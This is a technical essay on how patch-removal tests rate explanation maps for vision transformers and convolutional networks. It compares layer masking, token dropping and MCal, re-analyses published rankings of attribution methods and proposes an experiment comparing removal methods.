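With layer masking, as with token dropping, the values of the hidden pixels can't affect the output. The shape of the hidden region can still affect it, because filters at the region's edge cover both real pixels and padding. Layer masking makes this mixture look natural but doesn't remove it.

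Balasubramanian and Feizi measured the area under a ResNet-50's accuracy curve as they removed patches from ImageNet images. A larger area is better here because they were testing the removal method, not an explanation map.

| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Average colour | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

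The ResNet-50 still had over 70% accuracy with half of the patches missing at random. Its predictions also stayed spread over more classes than with black or grey patches.

The order of the columns is more informative than the size of the improvement. With black or grey patches, removing random patches hurt accuracy more than removing the most salient ones, so a removal test would have rated a random map above a sensible one. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking more like a maze than a single dark area does. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches hurt accuracy more, as it should.

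Most of the benefit of layer masking comes from the neighbour padding. Averaged over several kinds of regions and removal orders, the accuracy area was 0.440 for grey patches, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros around the hole and 0.560 for layer masking with neighbour padding. This fits the idea that false edges cause much of the missingness bias in convolutional networks.

### Testing whether the outline gives the object away

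Balasubramanian and Feizi measured the effect of mask shape by hiding each object with a mask that followed its outline, then cutting that mask into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers as much of the image but no longer has the object's shape. If the network relies on the outline, its accuracy with the intact mask should be higher than if it didn't, and the accuracy gap between the two masks smaller.

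Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the object hidden and the highest with the broken mask. The paper takes this larger gap between the two accuracies as a sign that layer masking depends least on shape. The gap alone isn't conclusive, because the broken mask uncovers part of the object. A gentler removal method lets the network use the uncovered parts better, which widens the gap whether or not shape matters.

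The accuracy with the object hidden is stronger evidence. Black and grey masks disrupt the network more, yet it classified the hidden object correctly more often with them, so the outline, perhaps along with the colour, must have helped. For T-shirts, accuracy under black or grey masks could even be higher with the object hidden than with the broken mask.

The mask can mislead the network in the other direction too. Under a black mask, the ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse. An experimenter who saw only the fall in accuracy might overestimate how much the network depended on the bird's plumage.

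Training with heavy augmentation, some of which greys out parts of the photos, made the ResNet-50 much more tolerant of grey patches. Its average accuracy with black or grey masks then matched or exceeded that of layer masking. But it still seemed to use the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Training can therefore reduce the effect of a fill colour without removing the effect of the outline.

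Layer masking also improved LIME. Balasubramanian and Feizi made LIME maps of 512 photos with each removal method, then greyed out the 20 highest-ranked patches. Accuracy fell to 0.334 for the maps made with layer masking, against 0.609 for grey and 0.701 for black. Greying out patches in the test should have favoured the maps made with grey patches, so layer masking's lead is convincing.

A removal test without a fill colour therefore doesn't require a transformer. Layer masking even works on single pixels, which token dropping can't do. However, DeiT transformers tolerated missing patches better than a ResNet-50 with layer masking, and each type of layer needs its own masked version. Layer masking is a good option for someone who has to explain a convolutional network, but it is not a strong reason to choose that kind of network.

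### MCal: correcting the logits

MCal, the correction by Sridhar and colleagues, leaves both the network and the black patches as they are and adjusts only the output. If z is the list of logits for an altered image, the corrected logits are

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. An optimiser chooses both to minimise a loss that uses the network's own labels for the intact images:

loss = average over image pairs of −log(corrected probability of the intact image's label)

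With the four classes in Sridhar and colleagues' brain scans, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and fitting took at most five seconds in their timing runs. The loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there would be about a million numbers. The researchers warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest keeping only the diagonal of W.

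Suppose a scan with irrelevant patches blacked out has logits of 1.0 for "tumor" and 1.8 for "healthy", so the probability of "tumor" is 0.31. If W leaves the logits unchanged and b adds 1.2 to "tumor", the logits become 2.2 and 1.8, the probability of "tumor" rises to 0.60, and the predicted label changes back to "tumor".

MCal was tested on a ViT-B/16 using brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, with the share of black patches ranging from 0 to 15/16. In the reported results, MCal often left less missingness bias than either retraining the network with random patches missing or modifying it to mask attention. Retraining left a bias of 0.0007 on the brain scans, 0.027 on the chest X-rays and 0.022 on the tissue images.

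The comparison with retraining slightly favors MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each share of missing patches, while a single retrained network had to handle all of them. With a single correction for all shares, MCal typically did worse than retraining. The result still shows that simple corrections can remove much of the bias when the amount of missing content is known, as it always is in a removal test.

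If MCal did better than attention masking, the attention-masked ViT must have had some bias left, at least by this measure. Some of that measured bias may be a proper response to lost evidence, since the measure counts any shift in the predicted classes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ViT has no bias just because its missing patches have no tokens.

### Can MCal clean up a removal test?

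Because MCal is designed to restore the original label, it can hide the drop that a removal test measures. A scan whose tumor is covered might have the same logits as the one above, 1.0 and 1.8, and MCal would also raise its probability of "tumor" to 0.60. MCal also can't remove the unfair advantage of scattered maps, because its correction depends on how much of the image is missing, not on which patches are missing or how they are arranged.

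The paper's own tests of explanations show this difficulty. Sridhar and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP, another method based on Shapley values, to the brain-scan classifier with and without MCal. They measured two drops in the probability of the predicted class:

- sufficiency = probability for the full image − probability with only the top-ranked patches visible
- sensitivity = probability for the full image − probability with the top-ranked patches removed

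MCal lowered both sufficiency and sensitivity. The paper interprets the lower sufficiency as better explanations and the lower sensitivity as a more robust network. But a more faithful map should lower the sufficiency drop and raise the sensitivity drop, since removing the right patches should do more damage. One would expect both to fall if the corrected network simply stayed more confident whatever was missing.

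MCal is therefore more useful for making a classifier's predictions on incomplete images reasonable than for deciding which map is faithful. It could still serve as a diagnostic. If a simple correction fitted on random removals greatly changes a ViT's predictions when tokens are dropped, the model probably doesn't handle missing tokens well.

### Which premises hold

The attention formula guarantees that a dropped patch's content and fill colour have no influence on a plain ViT. The network can still use the shape of the gap, but the shape should matter little unless training has linked it to the class. An experimenter can check this by running the broken-mask test with dropped tokens instead of painted regions.

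The network and the images determine whether missing tokens are handled normally and whether stable predictions mean an absence of bias. The most direct check is to remove random patches and compare the original network's predictions with the fine-tuned copy's at each level of removal. Scores warrant caution beyond the level where the predictions diverge. In Covert and colleagues' networks, this happened when about a quarter of the patches had been removed.

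The other two premises are too strong. A test on a partial image measures how the output depends on the patches still visible, so patches that work together or duplicate each other need tests in both orders of removal. Dropping tokens removes a real source of error from the test, but a result from a ViT applies only to that ViT, and a researcher who wants to explain a ResNet still has to test the ResNet.

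## How far rankings of explanation methods change when tokens are dropped

Token dropping matters to someone choosing an explanation method only if it changes which methods score best. A researcher could test this by scoring the same attribution maps twice on the same ViT and photos, once with the removed patches painted over and once with their tokens dropped. The rank correlation between the two resulting rankings of methods would measure how closely they agree.

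No published study seems to have compared how the same explanation methods rank when tokens are dropped and when pixels are altered. Jain and colleagues tested four explanation maps on a ViT with dropped tokens, but three were LIME maps from different networks and the fourth was random. Other studies have ranked many methods using either dropped tokens or altered pixels. Their results suggest how much the rankings might change and what a direct comparison would have to control for.

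### Eleven methods ranked with tokens missing

The most detailed ranking of explanation methods with tokens dropped comes from Covert and colleagues, who compared ViT Shapley with ten older methods and a random order. They masked attention to the deleted patches, which has the same effect as dropping the tokens. They ran the test on a copy of the classifier they had fine-tuned on incomplete images, so the scores don't measure how the methods perform on the original network.

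The table lists the methods by their deletion score on ImageNette. Last-layer attention rates each patch by how strongly the class token attends to it in the final layer. Leave-one-out occludes one patch at a time.

| Method | Deletion, ImageNette | Insertion, ImageNette | Deletion, pets | Deletion, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.388 | 0.307 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.779 | 0.967 | 0.466 | 0.551 |
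| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.494 | 0.592 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.808 | 0.950 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.573 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.672 | 0.692 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.717 | 0.681 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.834 | 0.813 |
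| VarGrad | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.835 | 0.823 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.845 | 0.847 |

Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion. ViT Shapley has the best score in every column. On deletion, the same four methods rank second to fifth in all three datasets, but in a different order each time.

ImageNette deletion scores are very high because the objects are large, the network has only ten classes, and fine-tuning has trained it to classify images from a few patches. Even when patches are removed at random, the correct class keeps an average probability of 0.951 over the whole curve, so a poor map and a random one get similar deletion scores. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did hardly better than random on deletion and worse than random on insertion.

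The ranking also depends on which class the maps explain. When they explain the nine wrong classes of each ImageNette photo, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) drops from second place to last on deletion, averaging 0.022 against 0.005 for a random removal order. Its maps hardly differ between classes, so its map for "church" on a photo of a dog still marks the dog, and removing the dog first makes "church" more likely.

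### What else changes the ranking

Covert and colleagues don't report rank correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate them. The table below compares the ImageNette deletion ranking on ViT-Base with rankings that each change one thing, leaving out the random order.

| Change from the reference | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Pet photos | 0.97 |
| X-rays | 0.90 |
| A classifier trained with missing patches from the start | 0.90 |
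| ViT-Tiny | 0.79 |
| ViT-Small | 0.65 |
| Insertion instead of deletion | 0.58 |
| Gradients for pixels instead of patch embeddings | 0.46 |
| ViT-Large | 0.27 |

The choice of images has little effect on the ranking, but network size can change it a lot. The correlation between the rankings on ViT-Base and ViT-Large is only 0.27, mostly because SmoothGrad and VarGrad were tenth and eleventh on ViT-Base but second and fourth on ViT-Large. Both methods used gradients with respect to the patch embeddings. If all the gradient methods use pixels instead, the correlation rises to 0.91. How the gradients are computed can therefore change the ranking far more than switching from everyday photos to X-rays.

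By these values, if painted patches and dropped tokens produced rankings with a correlation of 0.8 on the same maps, the removal method would matter about as much as replacing ViT-Base with ViT-Tiny. We can learn little from comparing a dropped-token ranking in one paper with a painted-pixel ranking in another, because the papers usually differ in several of these ways at once.

One experiment by Covert and colleagues comes close to the missing comparison. Two versions of their ROAR-like test used attention masking, one on the fine-tuned copy and the other on a separately trained network. In both, removing the patches that ViT Shapley ranked highest lowered accuracy fastest. Several older methods did better than ViT Shapley in the version with black patches and retraining, but this may be because the shape of the removed area leaked information, rather than because the patches were black.

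The team also had a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on black patches. They could have measured how far the rankings change for fine-tuned networks by scoring the same maps on both fine-tuned copies.

### Recent rankings from altered pixels

*What Helps—and What Hurts* introduces BiCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that keeps negative scores. The paper compares BiCAM with three other methods on a ViT-B/16 by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once starting with the most relevant patch and once starting with the least relevant. Its faithfulness score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, as in Symmetric Relevance Gain.

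| Method | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |

The methods rank in the same order on ImageNet and on VOC and COCO, where one photo can show several kinds of object. But on ImageNet, BiCAM's lead comes entirely from removing the lowest-ranked patches first. When the highest-ranked patches are removed first, AGCAM, which weights attention by its gradients for the class, does slightly better, with an area of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165.

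*Learn to Rank* tests more methods, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos. It introduces AHA, a network that learns to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The table gives the scores for the class each classifier predicted, averaged over the paper's three fills.

| Method | How it makes a map | Deletion, ViT-B/16 | Insertion, ViT-B/16 | Deletion, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
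| AHA | A trained network predicts it | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.147 |
| TIS | Removes subsets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 |
| MDA | Searches for the patch order with the best scores | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.197 |
| Bidirectional attention | Combines attention and gradients | 0.160 | 0.596 | 0.189 |
| Transition attention | Traces attention through the layers, with Integrated Gradients | 0.165 | 0.583 | 0.202 |
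| LeGrad | Uses gradients of the attention scores | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.192 |
| ViT-CX | Measures the effect of patch tokens on the output | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights features by gradients | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.234 |

ViT-B/32 is a similar network with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The tests used the same photos and fills for both networks. For the eight existing methods, the deletion rankings on the two networks have a Spearman correlation of only 0.57. MDA falls from second to fifth among them, and Integrated Gradients rises from seventh to third.

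*DAVE* also tests its maps by altering pixels. Its method separates the gradient into stable and noisy parts, discards the noisy part, and averages the stable part over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the photo. This gives every pixel a score. A test that drops tokens would have to pool these scores into patches and lose the fine detail the method was designed to provide.

The same applies to AHA. *Learn to Rank* attributes AHA's strength to locating important areas more precisely than patch-level methods do. If AHA fell behind TIS once tokens were dropped, the reason could be that dropping tokens is a coarser test, whether or not painted pixels had caused an artefact. For a fair comparison with dropping, the painting therefore has to cover whole patches.

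### Why the published tables can't settle the question

Only a few methods appear both in studies that drop tokens and in studies that replace pixels. When the maps explain the correct class, LRP beats attention rollout in every deletion test by Covert and colleagues, who drop tokens. It also does so in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, which blacks out patches. For these two methods, at least, there is no sign that the removal method affects the ranking.

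The relative ranking of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM is less consistent. Integrated Gradients has a much better deletion score when pixels are altered, 0.186 against 0.286 on ViT-B/16. When tokens were dropped, the two were almost tied on ImageNette, and Grad-CAM was ahead on pets, on X-rays and on the three other sizes of ViT. This could be an artefact, because Integrated Gradients usually marks scattered pixels, which tend to do well when pixels are deleted one by one, and pooling into patches removes that advantage. But the two studies may also have tested different versions of Grad-CAM, whose scores on a ViT depend on the layer it uses.

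Scores are even harder to compare between set-ups than rankings. *What Helps—and What Hurts* leaves ViT Shapley out of its faithfulness comparison because the method "achieves only 0.294" on ImageNette. That figure is the difference between ViT Shapley's insertion and deletion scores in the first table above, 0.985 − 0.691. The same calculation gives LRP 0.188 on ImageNette, but LRP scores 0.340 in the newer paper's own ImageNet test. Since a method's score can nearly double between the two set-ups, 0.294 is no reason to exclude ViT Shapley, which scored well above LRP when both were tested the same way. The paper gives a better reason elsewhere, that ViT Shapley's trained explainer didn't scale to 1,000 classes.

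### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues measured how well rankings of 13 explanation methods carry over between architectures, using eight networks and the same 1,000 photos. They dropped no tokens, but their benchmark helps show how much a ranking depends on the network.

On the Pointing Game, the average Spearman correlation between two networks' rankings of the explanation methods was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box in 98% of photos on the ResNet-50 and in 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the roughly 61% expected from a random point. Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order derivatives, dropped from 97% on the ResNet-50 to 49% on the ViT-B/16. The researchers attribute this drop to a denominator in its formula that can come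 close to zero when every token attends to every other.

The Pointing Game tests whether a map locates the object, so these rankings are weak evidence about faithfulness. It is also a lenient test of location. When the researchers measured the share of each map's total score that fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60%, and VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

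Their removal tests are more relevant here. One of them, faithfulness correlation, works like μFidelity. It alters random sets of pixels and correlates the drops in the output with the sums of the altered pixels' attribution scores.

The averages for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085. No method did consistently better than the others in a statistical test (p = 0.57).

The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the photo, so altering one would usually barely change the output. Each photo also had only 20 sets. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the researchers found 0.22 to 0.25 across photos, so a single photo's result is almost entirely noise. Averages over 1,000 photos should be much steadier, with a standard error of about 0.007. Some of the differences between these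 averages may therefore be real, but they don't favour the same methods on every network.

Covert and colleagues computed a similar correlation with tokens missing and got values between 0.68 and 0.71 for most methods on ImageNette. These values probably reflect how many patches were removed more than the token dropping itself, because the removed sets ranged from no patches to all of them. If a map has no negative scores, a larger set nearly always has a larger total score and tends to cause a larger drop. A map that gave every patch the same score would probably reach about 0.7 too. For the wrong classes, most of the same methods scored about −0.68, as one would expect if the number of missing patches determined the result.

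Nishankar and colleagues also report a faithfulness estimate, which alters pixels in steps of 448 and again compares attribution scores with changes in the output. Calculated from the published values, the Spearman correlation between method rankings is 0.49 for the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16, and 0.15 for the ResNet-50 and MaxViT-S, a transformer that combines local attention with attention across a sparse grid. These results are weak because the differences between methods weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). They agree with the Pointing Game results, though, and a change of network could easily hide any effect of the removal method.

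### When a method and its test remove patches the same way

A method that builds its maps by dropping tokens has an advantage in a test that also drops tokens. Covert and colleagues, for example, trained ViT Shapley on the outputs of the fine-tuned classifier with masked attention, then scored it on that same classifier, also with masked attention. They made their RISE and leave-one-out maps with black patches, so those two methods were tested with a kind of removal they had not used.

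ViT Shapley also led on the separately trained network, so its success doesn't depend on one set of weights. But that network used masked attention too, so the methods with black patches were still at a disadvantage.

KernelSHAP, which estimates the same Shapley values by brute force, scored better still, with a deletion score of 0.589 and an insertion score of 0.990 on 100 photos. This could mean either that Shapley values are faithful and ViT Shapley only approximates them, or that a map scores better the more closely it reproduces what the test does.

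In the extreme case, an explanation method could run the deletion test itself, try many orders and return the one with the lowest score. MDA does something like this, and AHA learns to do it from training photos. The low score would be valid if removing patches caused no artefacts, because the search would have found the patches whose loss lowers the output fastest. But the search will also exploit any artefacts, so the advantage these methods gain is harmful only to the extent that the removal method is flawed.

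*Learn to Rank* has some evidence that a method's scores don't depend only on whether it removes patches the same way the test does. TIS builds its maps by removing tokens, yet it had the best deletion and insertion scores of the eight existing methods when the test painted over pixels. AHA's lead is harder to judge because it was trained to optimise the scores in the table. Its deletion score on ViT-B/16 improved from 0.138 to 0.122 with three further steps of optimisation on each test photo. The paper reports that AHA also does well on ROAD and on a test of whether maps match object outlines.

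A researcher can measure the advantage by building two versions of a map and testing each in both ways. Suppose RISE has the following scores, which are invented, and higher is better:

| | Tested with black patches | Tested with dropped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Built with black patches | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Built with dropped tokens | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The advantage of a match is half the difference between the two matching cells and the two others:

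½ × [(0.40 + 0.44) − (0.34 + 0.36)] = 0.07

If RISE then beats gradient saliency by 0.05 in a test that matches its maps, the match alone could account for its lead.

### The missing experiment

A direct comparison doesn't need new methods or much computation. It could work like this:

1. Take an ordinary ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, with no missing patches in its training, and 1,000 validation photos.
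2. Compute maps for the predicted class with gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, attention rollout and LRP. Add two versions each of LIME, RISE and occlusion, one built with black patches and one with dropped tokens.
3. Pool every map into 196 patch scores by a rule chosen in advance, and repeat the analysis with a second rule, such as absolute instead of signed scores.
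4. Add a random map.
5. Remove patches four at a time in both orders, once by dropping tokens and once each with black, the average colour, noise, a blur and inpainting. Always fill whole patches.
6. Rank the twelve real maps under each removal method by the difference between the two areas, and calculate Kendall's τ between the dropped-token ranking and each of the others.

The correlation needs a confidence interval, which the researcher can get by bootstrapping. Each repetition draws 1,000 photos with replacement from the original 1,000 and recomputes both rankings and τ, using the same drawn photos for every removal method. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the τ values form the interval. It reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of photos, so τ could still differ for another set of explanation methods.

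Interpreting τ also requires a baseline. The researcher could split the photos in half and rank the explanation methods on each half, using the same removal method for both. If τ between those two rankings is only 0.90, a τ of 0.88 between black patches and dropped tokens is no evidence of a difference. Correlations between pairs of fills are an equally useful baseline, because changing the fill can change the rankings even when no tokens are dropped.

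Finally, the researcher should repeat the test on two copies of the network, one fine-tuned with black patches and the other with missing tokens. Both tests should use the original network's maps, so that only the test changes.

With 13 maps, six removal methods, two orders and 49 steps, the main test takes about 7.6 million predictions. Covert and colleagues took up to two hours to run KernelSHAP with 1.2 million predictions. At that speed, the main test would take about 13 hours and the two copies another 26 in total, plus the time to make the maps and inpaint the photos. ROAR's 2,700 training runs took far more computation.

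### How to read the result

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Dropped tokens and all fills agree about as well as two halves of the photos do | The removal method hardly affects the ranking on this ViT |
| The fills disagree with one another | The choice of fill affects the ranking, and dropping tokens avoids that choice |
| The fills agree with one another but not with dropped tokens | The fills share an artefact, or missing tokens have an effect of their own |
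| Only LIME, RISE and occlusion change places | The match between map and test is probably the cause |
| The random map beats several methods under one removal method only | That removal method is unreliable on this ViT |

If the fills give rankings that agree with one another but not with token dropping, the fine-tuned copies can help to find the cause. If black patches on the copy trained with them give the same ranking as dropped tokens on the original network, the black patches probably distorted the original ranking, since it changed once the network had learned to ignore them. If dropping tokens on the copy trained with dropped tokens gives the ranking that the fills gave on the original, the missing tokens probably disturbed the original network. A new ranking on both copies would be harder to interpret, because a fine-tuned network may infer the missing content from the remaining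 patches.

Agreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right. To find out, the researcher could use the check from the F-Fidelity paper and add increasing amounts of noise to one good map. The correct order of the noisy maps is known, so the removal method that recovers it more often is better.

Rankings will probably change moderately when tokens are dropped instead of blacked out. A ViT is fairly robust to black patches, so the methods whose scores differ most should keep their order, while those with nearly equal scores may swap places. This guess is less certain for medical classifiers, where black patches can push predictions towards "healthy".
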